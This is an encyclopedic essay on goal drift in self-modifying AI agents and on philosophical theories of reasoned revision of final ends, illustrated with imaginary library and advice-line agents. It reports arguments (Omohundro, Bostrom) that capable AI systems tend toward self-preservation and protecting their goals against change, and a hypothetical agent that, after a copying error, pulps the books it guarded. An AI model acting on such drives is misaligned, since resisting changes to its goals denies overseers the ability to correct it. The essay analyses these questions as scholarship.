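# Goal Drift in Self-Modifying Agents and the Reasoned Revision of Ends

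## Two ways an agent's goals can change

Goal drift is a change in an agent's ultimate goals that does not come from its thinking about what is worth pursuing. AI safety researchers ask whether a system that rewrites its own program, or builds a more capable replacement, will keep its original goals. Philosophers have a much older dispute about whether reasoning can revise a person's ends or only the means to them. Both questions apply to self-improving AI. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) describes and disputes the standard account of AI catastrophe, in which a system improves itself because greater ability serves almost any goal, and each improved system does the same until nobody can control the resulting agents. What those agents would do depends on whether and how their goals change along the way.

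An imaginary software agent runs a library and has a single goal, to keep as many printed volumes in existence as it can. After some years it examines this goal. It has been guarding forty thousand copies of one out-of-date railway timetable as carefully as forty thousand different works, and it can find nothing in the extra copies worth guarding. It concludes that volumes are worth keeping only for their texts, and it changes its goal to keeping as many different texts as possible in readable condition. Later it moves to new hardware by copying itself, starting the copy and deleting the original. An error in the copying flips a sign in the file that scores outcomes, and the agent misses it because it checks its program files but not that one. The copy counts every surviving text as a loss and starts sending the library's books to be pulped.

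The number of volumes was at first the agent's *final goal*, or end, meaning that the agent pursued it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If the agent had kept volumes only because texts need paper to be printed on, letting the duplicates go would have been a better choice of means to the same end. Both episodes involve *self-modification*, which is any change an agent makes to its own code, memory, goals or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). It also includes building a *successor*, the later version or new agent that will act after the change, such as the copy on the new hardware.

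The move from volumes to texts is a *reasoned revision*, a change in final goals produced by considerations that the agent takes to bear on what to value. The move from saving texts to destroying them is *drift*, a change in final goals not produced by such considerations. Neither term implies that the new goal is good or bad, since an agent can reason its way to a dreadful goal and a stray sign could by luck repair a bad one.

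### The argument for keeping one's goals

The best-known argument about such changes predicts that a capable agent would try to prevent them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the *utility function*, the rule by which a system scores how desirable each outcome is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains the reasoning without mathematics. When an agent alters its own software, the alteration affects everything it does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm therefore benefits the agent for the whole of its future, but a subtle change to its goal lasts just as long and may make all its later behaviour bad by the standards of its current goal. In his example, an agent that loves books suffers a mutation, or listens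 to a malicious arsonist, and ends up with the goal of burning them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term *goal-content integrity* for an agent's reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which is that it is more likely to act to achieve them in the future if it still has them. He restricts the argument to final goals, since any intelligent agent will drop and replace subgoals as it learns. He also considers this reason more fundamental than the reason to stay alive. Software can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of itself, so losing one body may matter little to it as long as it keeps the goal its bodies served. Bostrom repeated the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the book lists self-preservation and goal-content integrity first among the subgoals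 that are useful to almost any agent.

The argument needs three premises. The first is that the agent ranks its options by the final goals it has now. The second is that it expects its later self to have some influence on how things turn out. The third is that its later self will use that influence to serve the agent's current goals if it still has them, and mostly won't otherwise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the plainest example, in which a powerful agent switches from maximizing the number of paperclips to minimizing it, and there will probably be fewer paperclips as a result. The argument depends most on the word "now" in the first premise, and a formal model of a chess-playing agent makes that condition precise.

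The argument counts against both of the library agent's changes. An agent that cares about texts will discard the timetables, so it does badly by the standard of volumes kept. An agent that ranked its options only by volumes kept would have treated reasoning about duplicates as a hazard. The library agent therefore cannot have been quite that kind of agent, and it is disputed whether a rational agent must be.

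*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, denies that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to an end, while ends-rationality concerns the choice of the ends themselves. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unserved, the agent no longer has it. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic answers with a simplified version of an example from it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that this decision is a mistake when she makes it, because she still wants the wall blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. A co-author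 replies in the same discussion that the paper rejects only the claim that means-rationality alone requires an advanced AI to keep its goals, and that there may be other grounds for expecting it to.

Whether the critic is right depends on what having a goal involves. If Marian cares about the state of the wall on the second day, regardless of what she wants by then, the critic is right. If she cares only about acting well on whichever goals she has at the time, she has done nothing wrong. For predicting behaviour, it is enough that agents are biased toward preserving their goals, even if reason doesn't require it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality biases even an agent with randomly selected desires toward choices that preserve those desires.

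### The exceptions Bostrom allows

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goals. One is social signaling. An agent that others can inspect may adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that partners will trust it with deals it would otherwise miss. Omohundro's talk includes a harsher version, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent deters its enemies by acquiring a visible desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it. An agent may also change its goals when others have preferences about them and it can gain by satisfying or frustrating those preferences. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) includes several cases of this kind. A system that has become very poor accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system accepts a goal that keeps part of its old one rather than be destroyed. In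 Bostrom's remaining two situations, an agent may drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than its rare use justifies, or it may have final goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become an agent motivated by compassion.

In most of these cases, the agent gives up a goal because its present goals recommend doing so in its situation. These cases are exceptions to the conclusion that agents keep their goals, but they don't undermine the reasoning behind it. Although the agent changes on purpose, they also count as drift under the definitions above, because a reason to have a goal, such as a marketer's payment, may have no bearing on whether the goal is worth having. The agent that wants to become compassionate comes closer to reasoned revision, because it changes in response to something it already considers relevant to what it should value.

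### Wanting to keep a goal and managing to

The argument is about what an agent would want, given its present goals, and an agent can fail to get what it wants. It therefore does not show that goals will stay the same. The library agent had every reason to carry its concern for texts over to the new hardware, but it lost that concern anyway.

To preserve its goal, an agent has to know what that goal is. Omohundro points out that designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, so the system must work out what the goal is before it can protect it. The agent must also be able to tell whether a given modification leaves the goal intact. Bostrom warns that the values of human minds copied into computers could easily become corrupted during the copying or during later enhancement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by Salib, starts from the same problem. No reliable method yet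 exists for ensuring that a more capable system shares its creator's goals, which gives people a reason not to build such systems and gives an AI the same reason not to build or become one. Until such a method exists, the more strongly an agent wants to preserve its goal, the stronger the case against self-improvement.

*AGI and Lock-In*, a report on long-term stability, takes a far more confident view, arguing that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly, far into the future. This is compatible with Salib's position, since Salib describes current technique and the report describes what a later technology would permit. Drift is most likely in the period between the two, when agents may have the motive to keep their goals but lack the means.

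### Why the orthogonality thesis makes this matter

Bostrom's paper also presents the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent, in some richer sense of "rational", would have to share certain values. He illustrates the difference with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that good goals will not appear by themselves as a system gets smarter, so designers have to build them in.

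The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it leaves open how an agent's goals actually tend to change. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips, and contrasts this with the view that any such AI would reflect on its goal and reject it as stupid. Suppose self-improvement tended to bring about *idealization*, the change an agent's desires would undergo if its information, imagination and reasoning improved in some specified way. The thesis could still be true but matter less in practice, because systems that began with strange goals would tend to abandon them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* argues that imagining a clever paperclip maximizer does not settle whether an agent vastly smarter than any human would work out that some things are not worth doing.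 *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) reconstructs Bostrom's defence as an appeal to final goals that are overwhelming and dynamically stable, but that defence claims only that a programmer *could* give a system such goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values, on the ground that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. Even if that holds for machines, it does not support idealization, since on the paper's own account both serve survival and growth.

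### The agent's reflective values and its makers'

An agent's *reflective values* are those it would hold after idealization, and its makers have reflective values too. Some philosophers hold a *full-information theory*, on which what is good for an agent is determined by what it would want, or would want its actual self to want, if it were fully informed and rational. Peter Railton's version, which uses the idea of a fully informed adviser, is among the best known. Such a theory defines what is good for each agent separately, so it does not guarantee that two agents who both idealize will want the same things.

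However hard an AI thought about its values, it might not arrive at ones that humans consider good. Writers on AI often overlook this and treat the two standards as one. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why they can differ. When people decide which of their traits to tone down and which to strengthen, they judge by their present sense of beauty, not by what would spread the most copies of their genes. A mind motivated by something other than beauty and kindness would choose differently. The comparison with evolution covers only part of the problem, because natural selection, unlike an AI company or a city council, has no values that reflection could improve.

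Suppose the council that commissioned the library agent wanted people to read. If the agent's reasoning changes its goal from volumes to readable texts, the goal moves closer to the council's reflective values and, quite possibly, to the agent's own. If the agent thinks further and decides that readers wear out the paper, it may lock the doors, with full information and no errors in its reasoning. That change could bring the goal closer to the agent's reflective values but further from the council's. An engineer who overwrites the goal by hand may instead bring it into line with what the council would want on reflection, contrary to anything the agent would have concluded itself.

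### Three questions to put to each case

Cases of goal change come from literatures that rarely use the same terms. None of the authors above uses the following questions, which are this reference's own device for comparing the cases:

1. What caused the change?
2. Would the earlier agent accept the process if it understood it?
3. Does the change move toward reflective values (the agent's or its makers'), away from them, or in no related direction?

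The question of acceptance concerns the process because an agent may endorse a way of changing before it shares the values that result. Bostrom's example is a person who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Likewise, the library agent might accept an honest examination of its goal without knowing how the examination would end, provided it cared about something besides the number of volumes. It would not accept a copying procedure that left the goal file unchecked.

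The direction of a change is harder to judge from a single case. Thinking about timetables probably moved the agent toward its own reflective values, since the change came from paying better attention to what it was guarding, though one bout of thinking falls well short of full idealization. The stray minus sign moved the agent about as far from those values as possible, but the fault that introduced it had no tendency to make agents hate texts. Another slip in the same file might have left the agent caring only about poetry, or changed nothing. Random errors will usually leave an agent further from any narrow target, because there are more ways to miss than to hit, so distance alone is not evidence of bias. Repeated misses on the same side, over many runs of the same process, would be.

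## Railton's fully informed adviser and what idealization requires

Judging whether a change in goals moves an agent toward its own reflective values requires knowing those values, and few agents could list them. Full-information theories offer a procedure for working them out. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases that make the procedure attractive. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Someone stops wanting to see a man hanged after learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, and the information seems responsible for the improvement. Loeb then criticizes the theories that philosophers have built on such cases.

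### The traveller who wants milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, developed one of these theories with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He is homesick, his stomach is unsettled, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus is an imaginary version of Lonnie who knows all this. He can see that plenty of clear fluid would soon restore Lonnie and even help with the homesickness, and also how distasteful Lonnie would find drinking it. If Lonnie-Plus had to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids rather than milk.

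The general procedure is to start with an actual person, A, and imagine an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that apply to them. He makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. Something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest identified in this way.

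Railton has A+ advise A because A+'s wants for himself would give the wrong answers. A+ knows everything, so he doesn't want more information for himself, but he may want the ignorant A to look for some. Even so, Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires of his own improved condition when he imagines being A. Giving a person that much knowledge may disturb the psychology that the procedure is meant to measure, much as reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one reports.

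Lonnie's main aim, to feel better, stays the same and the information changes only his choice of drink, so his case illustrates a correction of means. Railton extends the definition to ends by counting something as intrinsically good for A when it is in A's interest without reference to any other interest of A's. He does not assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests, and accepts that some people may have an interest in things others find repulsive. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on these intrinsic interests to argue that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

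### What the process has to include

Richard Brandt had proposed a different test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). On his view, a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for exposure to facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when it can affect the desire. Information is relevant if thinking about it in this way would change the desire, and it is available if the science of the day or public evidence supports it. A dislike of all dogs that comes from one childhood bite might fade as the person keeps picturing what most dogs are like. Brandt wanted any change to come from the information alone, without influence from anyone's prestige, from emotionally loaded language, or from reward and punishment.

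Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about reasons for action, not a person's good. Smith holds that a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in them. The fully rational version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination and adjusting her desires until they form a coherent, unified set, as a scientist looks for general principles behind scattered observations. Smith's boldest claim is that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. A person's tastes can be part of her circumstances, so one person may have reason to drink wine and another to drink beer.

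Smith argues that the concept of a reason presupposes that such agents would converge, but he does not prove that they would. If they would not, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. If he is right and there are such reasons, an AI and its makers would have the same reflective values about any given situation, provided both could become fully rational in his sense. Coherence alone gives little ground for expecting this. A collector and a philanthropist can each remove every conflict from their own desires and still disagree about what to do with a fortune. Smith would have to show that one of them has made a further mistake in reasoning.

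The three accounts differ in what they demand of the process:

| Requirement | Brandt | Railton | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information | All relevant information available at the time, plus logic | All facts about the person and the surroundings, with the laws of nature | All relevant true beliefs and no false ones |
| Vivid imagination | Repeated and ideally vivid attention to the information | Unlimited imaginative powers | Imagination as part of correct deliberation |
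| Coherence | Logical consistency only | Faultless choice of means, but no rule that ends must fit together | A coherent and unified set of desires |
| No tampering | An explicit ban on prestige, loaded language, reward and punishment | No explicit ban, but a warning about interference from the procedure | No separate ban, since only correct deliberation counts |

Other versions require less. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Bernard Williams required only that the agent avoid false beliefs, and David Lewis only that the agent imagine the options with complete accuracy.

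Brandt's method satisfies the ban on tampering more clearly than the others, but it raises a question about how the information changes the desire. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical book chapter, argues that he confuses associative conditioning with rational deliberation, and so separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational desires from irrational ones. If the dislike of dogs fades only because repetition has weakened an old association, the person need not have treated anything as relevant to whether dogs are worth liking. A final goal could change in the same way under Brandt's procedure, which would be drift rather than reasoned revision even though every fact involved was true.

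### The same facts, differently presented

All three accounts depend on a body of facts having a definite effect on a given person's desires. Velleman (1988) attacked this assumption in Brandt's theory. A person takes in a fact through some representation of it, such as a sentence, picture or diagram, and different representations of the same fact can affect the same person's desires differently. Suppose a fire destroys thirty of an archive's thousand manuscripts. A photograph of the ashes and a photograph of the 970 surviving manuscripts on their shelves may be equally accurate and vivid but could still leave a trustee with different views about whether to spend money on sprinklers or new acquisitions.

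A defender of Brandt might ask the trustee to look at both photographs and every other representation too. That removes the bias of a single picture but leaves open how long to look at each and which to look at last. Sobel has a better answer for some cases. He thinks the agent needs an accurate idea of what an option would be like as a part of her life, "phenomenological and otherwise". A person learns what pineapple tastes like better by tasting it than from any description. For options like this, experience is the natural standard for judging a presentation, but then it seems that an ideal adviser must somehow have experienced everything.

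### Can one adviser know every life?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view, a single standpoint that takes in every point of view a person would have in her possible lives. She doubts whether anyone could occupy it. A monk's life and a trial lawyer's life look different from the inside partly because each shapes the person who leads it, and someone with the lawyer's impatience may be unable to appreciate what the monk values in silence.

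David Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* raised a related problem. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the dispute by the writer Gwern, presents his argument as a series of options. If the adviser has not lived the lives, he may lack information that only experience provides. If he lives them one after another, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is a person's possible first kisses. Someone who has already experienced many of them can't experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, he can judge every life freshly, but his judgments might contradict each other, and the procedure doesn't determine how to combine them.

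Loeb largely agreed, according to Gwern's summary, and added practical difficulties. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and verdicts about what is good for a person might keep changing as more information came in. Brandt restricted the information to the science of the person's own day, which would avoid an endless inquiry but make the person's good depend implausibly on the date.

Several replies relax the demand for a perfect judge. In a thesis that Gwern summarizes, Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives in pairs, with a points system to break ties and remove circular rankings. He accepts that the ranking will be imprecise, as people's rankings of ice cream flavours are. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must adopt the viewpoint of each life, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is itself evaluative. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory with a more modest information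 condition might escape the objections. Gwern objects that the critics treat an ideal mind as though it were a human one. Human psychology describes only one of the kinds of mind that physics allows, so a mind that no human could have may still be possible.

Gwern's point answers the objections that rest on human memory and lifespan, and it has some force for artificial agents, which might keep many records of experience separate. It does little to resolve conflicting judgments, since a mind that perfectly remembered the monk's verdict and the lawyer's would still need some way to weigh them. Allowing the adviser to make mistakes is also difficult, because if what is good for A consists in what the adviser would want for A, it is unclear what the adviser could be mistaken about. Campbell and Gwern need some further standard, perhaps the verdict of a better adviser, and that adviser would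 face the same difficulty.

### Why the improved self should have authority

Even if a suitable adviser could exist, the person might have no reason to listen to him. In a 1994 paper that Murphy quotes on this point, Sobel argues that the limits that idealization removes play a fundamental part in how people value things. A woman who has time for one career may care about it partly because she gave up others for it. An adviser who remembers all of these careers might see hers as one of many. His opinion would be better informed, but he would no longer have the relation to her career that made it matter to her.

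Rosati questions the adviser's authority in another way. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. She also argues that full-information theories identify a person with her current system of motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. For example, someone may hold an ideal of generosity that conflicts with most of her present desires. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are themselves part of a person's motivational system, so full-information theories can take account of them.

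Beaulieu is right that the process can start from an ideal of generosity, among other things. But the ideal may not survive the process, and the person may then wonder why she should trust the result. Railton's answer is psychological. Someone who wonders whether a desire is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or has not thought carefully enough. If she becomes vividly convinced that with full information and sound reasoning she would not want to have the desire, she will presumably count this against acting on it, even if no rule of logic requires her to. This answer works well for people who care what they would think if they knew more, but not for an agent without that concern, such as one that wants only to maximize the number of volumes and regards every other standard as irrelevant.

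### Why idealize at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles these theories to use improved desires. Sobel explains the objection with Enoch's example of a watch. Charging a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, even with failing batteries. Improving a person's desires makes sense in the same way if there are independent facts about what is good for her. But a *subjectivist*, who holds that a person's desires make things good for her, cannot use that reason. Enoch concludes that subjectivists must either rely on actual desires, and so count obvious mistakes as good for people, or rely on improved desires with no reason of their own for improving them.

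Railton's version fits the example of the watch less neatly than this suggests. He holds that Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists in facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and that these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and assigns a radioactive event a probability of one fifth because the laws, not her opinion, make it one fifth. Lonnie-Plus's advice likewise tracks facts, but they are facts about Lonnie and not an independent order of values. Enoch could still ask why the facts an informed adviser would act on determine what is good for Lonnie, and the facts behind his present craving do not.

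Sobel's own reply is that there is something for idealization to get right, namely what the options are really like. An expert trying to find out a person's favourite ice cream will make sure that the taster's palate is clean before each sample, vary the order of the samples and make sure that the taster is equally hungry for each. These precautions ensure that the taster responds to the flavour itself, and the expert can take them without knowing in advance which flavour should win. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for the option as it is. Sobel adds that Enoch's suspicion of a rigged theory is odd, because anyone who wanted to rig one would choose a procedure with more predictable results. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and, as its title indicates, rejected the reply.

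Sobel discusses a weakness in the ice cream case. The taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, in which case the samples help her find a means to a fixed end. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel cites, would count only a person's actual intrinsic desires and use information to find out what satisfies them. Sobel replies that Enoch also rejects this approach, so it cannot rescue Enoch's argument. It is still a serious alternative for anyone interested in goal change, because on Hubin's view full information could leave every final goal unchanged.

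Sobel also limits his defense of idealization to accounts of well-being. An accurate impression of what an option would be like to live through helps someone choosing a career or a dessert, but it is less useful to an agent whose final goal concerns something nobody experiences, such as the number of volumes in a sealed store.

### When the order of learning matters

Railton raises another problem in a footnote. It seems fairly clear how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned one more fact, such as the effect of milk on dehydration. Adding such facts one at a time could lead to A+ only if their order makes no difference in the end, and Railton calls that a big "if".

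A small example shows what happens if it does make a difference. Suppose the library agent now has two final goals, keeping texts safe and having people read them, each with a weight of 0.5. It must decide whether to open a room of fragile manuscripts to the public, and it has two true accounts to study. Account A describes a fire that destroyed the last copy of a great poem. Account B describes a village where a small library taught a generation to read. Each account adds 0.25 to the weight of the goal it concerns and takes 0.25 from the other. This happens only if the goal it concerns already has a weight of at least 0.4, because an agent that cared less about that goal would not be moved by the account.

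| Order | Weight on safety at the start | After one account | After both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Keep the room closed |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Open the room |

If the agent reads about the fire first, its concern for readers falls to 0.25, and the story of the village no longer affects it. If it reads about the village first, its concern for safety falls to 0.25, and the fire no longer affects it. Both versions end up with the same true beliefs, and neither has conflicting goals or has been tampered with. Rereading both accounts would raise the first version's weight on safety to 1 and lower the second's to 0, so Brandt's repetition would increase the difference between them.

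If each account instead moved the weight halfway toward its own extreme, the account read last would have more influence. The weight on safety would end at 0.375 if the fire came first and at 0.625 if the village came first. If the agent kept alternating between the two, the weight would swing between about one third and two thirds. If each account moved the weight by a fixed 0.25, both orders would return it to 0.5. Two changes *commute* when A followed by B has the same result as B followed by A from any starting point. Whether changes in the desires of people or machines commute is an empirical question.

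Railton points out that people with different desires usually have different beliefs too, and that their desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. So if full information determined everything A+ believes, it might also largely determine what he wants. But this tendency is found among ordinary people, whose beliefs still differ in many ways, so it is weak evidence about how much their desires would differ if all their beliefs were the same.

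A defender who says that an agent unmoved by the village has not imagined it vividly enough needs evidence other than the agent's unchanged goals. The claim could be true of a person who skims the story, but if unchanged goals are the only evidence, the test assumes the result the defender prefers. It would be more honest to accept that some questions have no single answer. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A, and a reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism* compares this to baldness, which is real even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. The commenter suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. For the library agent, this means that its reflective values do not settle whether to open the room.

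Averaging the two orders would give 0.5, which is where the agent began. The agent could follow the order it prefers now, but it may have no preference, or its preference may rest on a mistake that the process was supposed to correct. It could ask which order it would choose after idealization, but that is circular, because it has to go through one of the orders before it can answer. The version that read about the fire first will probably approve of having done so, since the other order leads to an open room and damaged manuscripts. The other version will approve of its own order for the corresponding reason. This approval is not enough to justify either order, because a brainwashed agent might also approve of the process that produced it.

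An agent in this position has to use its current values to decide which improvements to trust, so it cannot discover its reflective values by waiting for a better-informed self to report them.

### Why the end point is not enough

If a sound process can end in two places, reaching one of them does not show that a process was sound. The rest of Lonnie's story illustrates this. He gives in to his craving, drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window, drinks two lukewarm bottles because the brand is familiar, and buys more for the night. He wakes up much better. On later trips he looks for similar drinks when he feels ill, and in time he comes to want clear fluids and dislike milk at those times. Railton stresses that this learning is largely unreflective and that Lonnie may never understand where the new desire came from. Another traveller in the story,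 Tad, wants clear fluids from the start, perhaps because he knows he is dehydrated and perhaps by luck.

The same desire can therefore come from full information, trial and error, chance or hypnosis. If clear fluids were a final goal for Lonnie, his gradual change would count as drift, because he never considers whether they are worth wanting, but it would be drift toward his own reflective values. Railton thinks that experience often brings people's wants closer to their interests in this way, but he warns that the mechanism is unreliable. He mentions a worker promoted to management who becomes less responsive to complaints than he had once wanted managers to be. The new attitude may suit his position, but his earlier self would hardly have welcomed it.

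The goal an agent ends up with can sometimes show that honest learning did not produce it. Under the rule in the table, no order of the two accounts makes the library agent hate texts, so an agent that has begun to pulp books must have changed in some other way. If honest learning could have produced the new goal, only the history of the change can show whether it did. That history has to include true information, vividly imagined, without incoherence or tampering. It also has to show how the information changed the goal, because Brandt's conditioning can meet all four requirements without the agent ever judging, as it would when deliberating about its ends, that anything it has learned bears on what to value.

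## An agent that deliberates about its own ends

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can deliberate about final ends. The doubt is usually called Humean, after David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. It takes the form of a dilemma. If an agent had a reason to adopt a new end, that reason must have come from something it already wanted, so the new end is a means to the old one and not final. If it had no such reason, the change just happened to it, which is drift. On this view, agents never revise their final ends through reasoning. Orthodox decision theory likewise takes ends as given. In *Choosing Ends*, an essay first published in 1994, Schmidtz (2008) cites Michael Resnik's remark that individual decision theory does not distinguish between the goals of killing oneself, making a million dollars and being a missionary.

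Suppose a city has a software agent answer its public advice line, with the single instruction to help people. At first the agent gives callers whatever they ask for. One caller rings every month to have the same benefit form filled in, though he could learn to do it himself in an afternoon. Another wants the quickest loan he can get, and his questions make it plain that he will gamble the money away. After some months the agent stops equating help with fulfilling requests and aims instead to leave callers able to run their own lives. It teaches the first caller to fill in the form, and tells the second what the loan will cost and who could help with his debts. A Humean will ask what the agent wanted all along. If it wanted callers to be satisfied in the long run, it has found a better means to that end, but if it wanted to fulfil requests, something has made it drift from its goal.

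### Settling what counts as help

Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends*, an essay of the early 1960s, that people do deliberate about ends, contrary to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about means. David Wiggins developed the idea in the 1970s. People often start from a vague want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, and have to work out what would count as one before they can look for ways to get it. Schmidtz gives a simpler case. Someone who wants aerobic exercise may decide to run two miles, and the run is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. In the same way, the advice agent's reason for teaching the driver comes from its old end, but the teaching is what helping him consists in, rather than a means to some later help, so the agent can pursue it for its own sake.

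Richardson (1994), in the chapter *Specifying ends* of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, calls this relation *specification* and distinguishes it from both deducing an action from a rule and choosing a means. Specification is possible because the ends people start with are not absolute. "Help people" need not mean helping every caller with everything. In a 1990 article, Richardson required that anything that strictly satisfies the new end also satisfy the old one, and that whatever the new end adds about who, when or how be relevant to the old one. By that standard, the advice agent is still revising its end when it decides that help includes teaching. Drift begins when something could satisfy the new end without being help. If an agent hung up on the driver so that he had to learn the form alone, he might become more capable, but few people would say the agent had helped him.

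A Humean can reply that the agent's final end never changed and that the agent only discovered what it was. *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (Spencer, 2022) examines whether it is rational to desire something vague for its own sake. If it isn't, a rational agent could not have had "help people" as its final end. Either those words stood for a precise end that the agent later discovered, or the agent had no complete end until it settled on one. "Discovered" seems the wrong word if two copies of the agent, with the same instruction and the same callers, could sensibly settle on different answers. But if both answers are sensible, the agent needs some reason to choose between them.

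### Making ends fit together

Richardson had offered such a reason in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. He argued that an agent should choose the specification that makes all its ends fit together best, and that trained skill in reading the situation helps it notice which ends are at stake. Suppose the advice agent has also come to care about telling callers the truth and sharing its time fairly among them. Giving the gambler only a lender's number conflicts with truthfulness, because the agent knows what the loan will cost him, and filling in the same form every month conflicts with fairness. Leaving callers able to manage fits both ends, so the agent has reason to choose that specification.

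Fit can also take an agent beyond its original end. In a review of Richardson's book, Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds that law school looks better the more he sees of medicine. No specification of being a doctor leads to law school, so the change needs support from his other judgments. Richardson disagrees with Henry Sidgwick and holds that some of our firmest judgments are about particular cases, not general principles. The advice agent may be more confident that it should not send this gambler straight to a lender than it is in any definition of help, and it can correct the definition to fit that judgment.

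An agent can easily make its ends coherent, though, if it is willing to drop whatever causes conflict. If the advice agent stopped caring about the truth, its remaining ends might fit together better than before. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), another dissertation, adds the objection that without some requirement of stability, minor changes in circumstances may radically change what counts as most coherent. For example, the agent's ends might fit together best on a busy Monday if help means short answers, and on a quiet Thursday if it means long lessons. If the agent rewrote its end each time, a fault in the telephone system could determine what it valued. The length of a queue is relevant to how the agent should help today, but it doesn't change what help is. A coherence theorist who accepts this objection should say that drift begins when such incidental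 circumstances determine the agent's ends.

The search for a better fit also has no natural stopping place. Elijah Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* cites Nietzsche's idea that any value ends up overcoming itself, as when a thorough training in intellectual honesty leads someone to question the value of honesty. In Richardson's model, the deliberator, not an ultimate principle, decides when deliberation is finished. Garver observes that some people would rather accept an end without reasons than risk having a later reason overthrow it. The city that runs the advice line might well have the same preference.

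### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz argues that an end adopted for the sake of an earlier one need not be a means to it. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. He calls her wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, after Socrates' "midwifery", because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. Why she chose surgery and why she now pursues it are separate questions. If she had wanted surgery only for its prestige, she would have no reason to pursue it once she stopped caring about prestige. But her wish to find a career is satisfied once she has one, and it can then disappear without weakening her commitment to surgery.

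Schmidtz extends the idea to a person's whole set of ends. People look for careers, spouses and ideals because they want something to live for. Finding this helps them survive, and survival comes to matter because of what they now live for. Since these ends support each other, people don't have to take any of them for granted. He compares the survival instinct that starts the process to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind.

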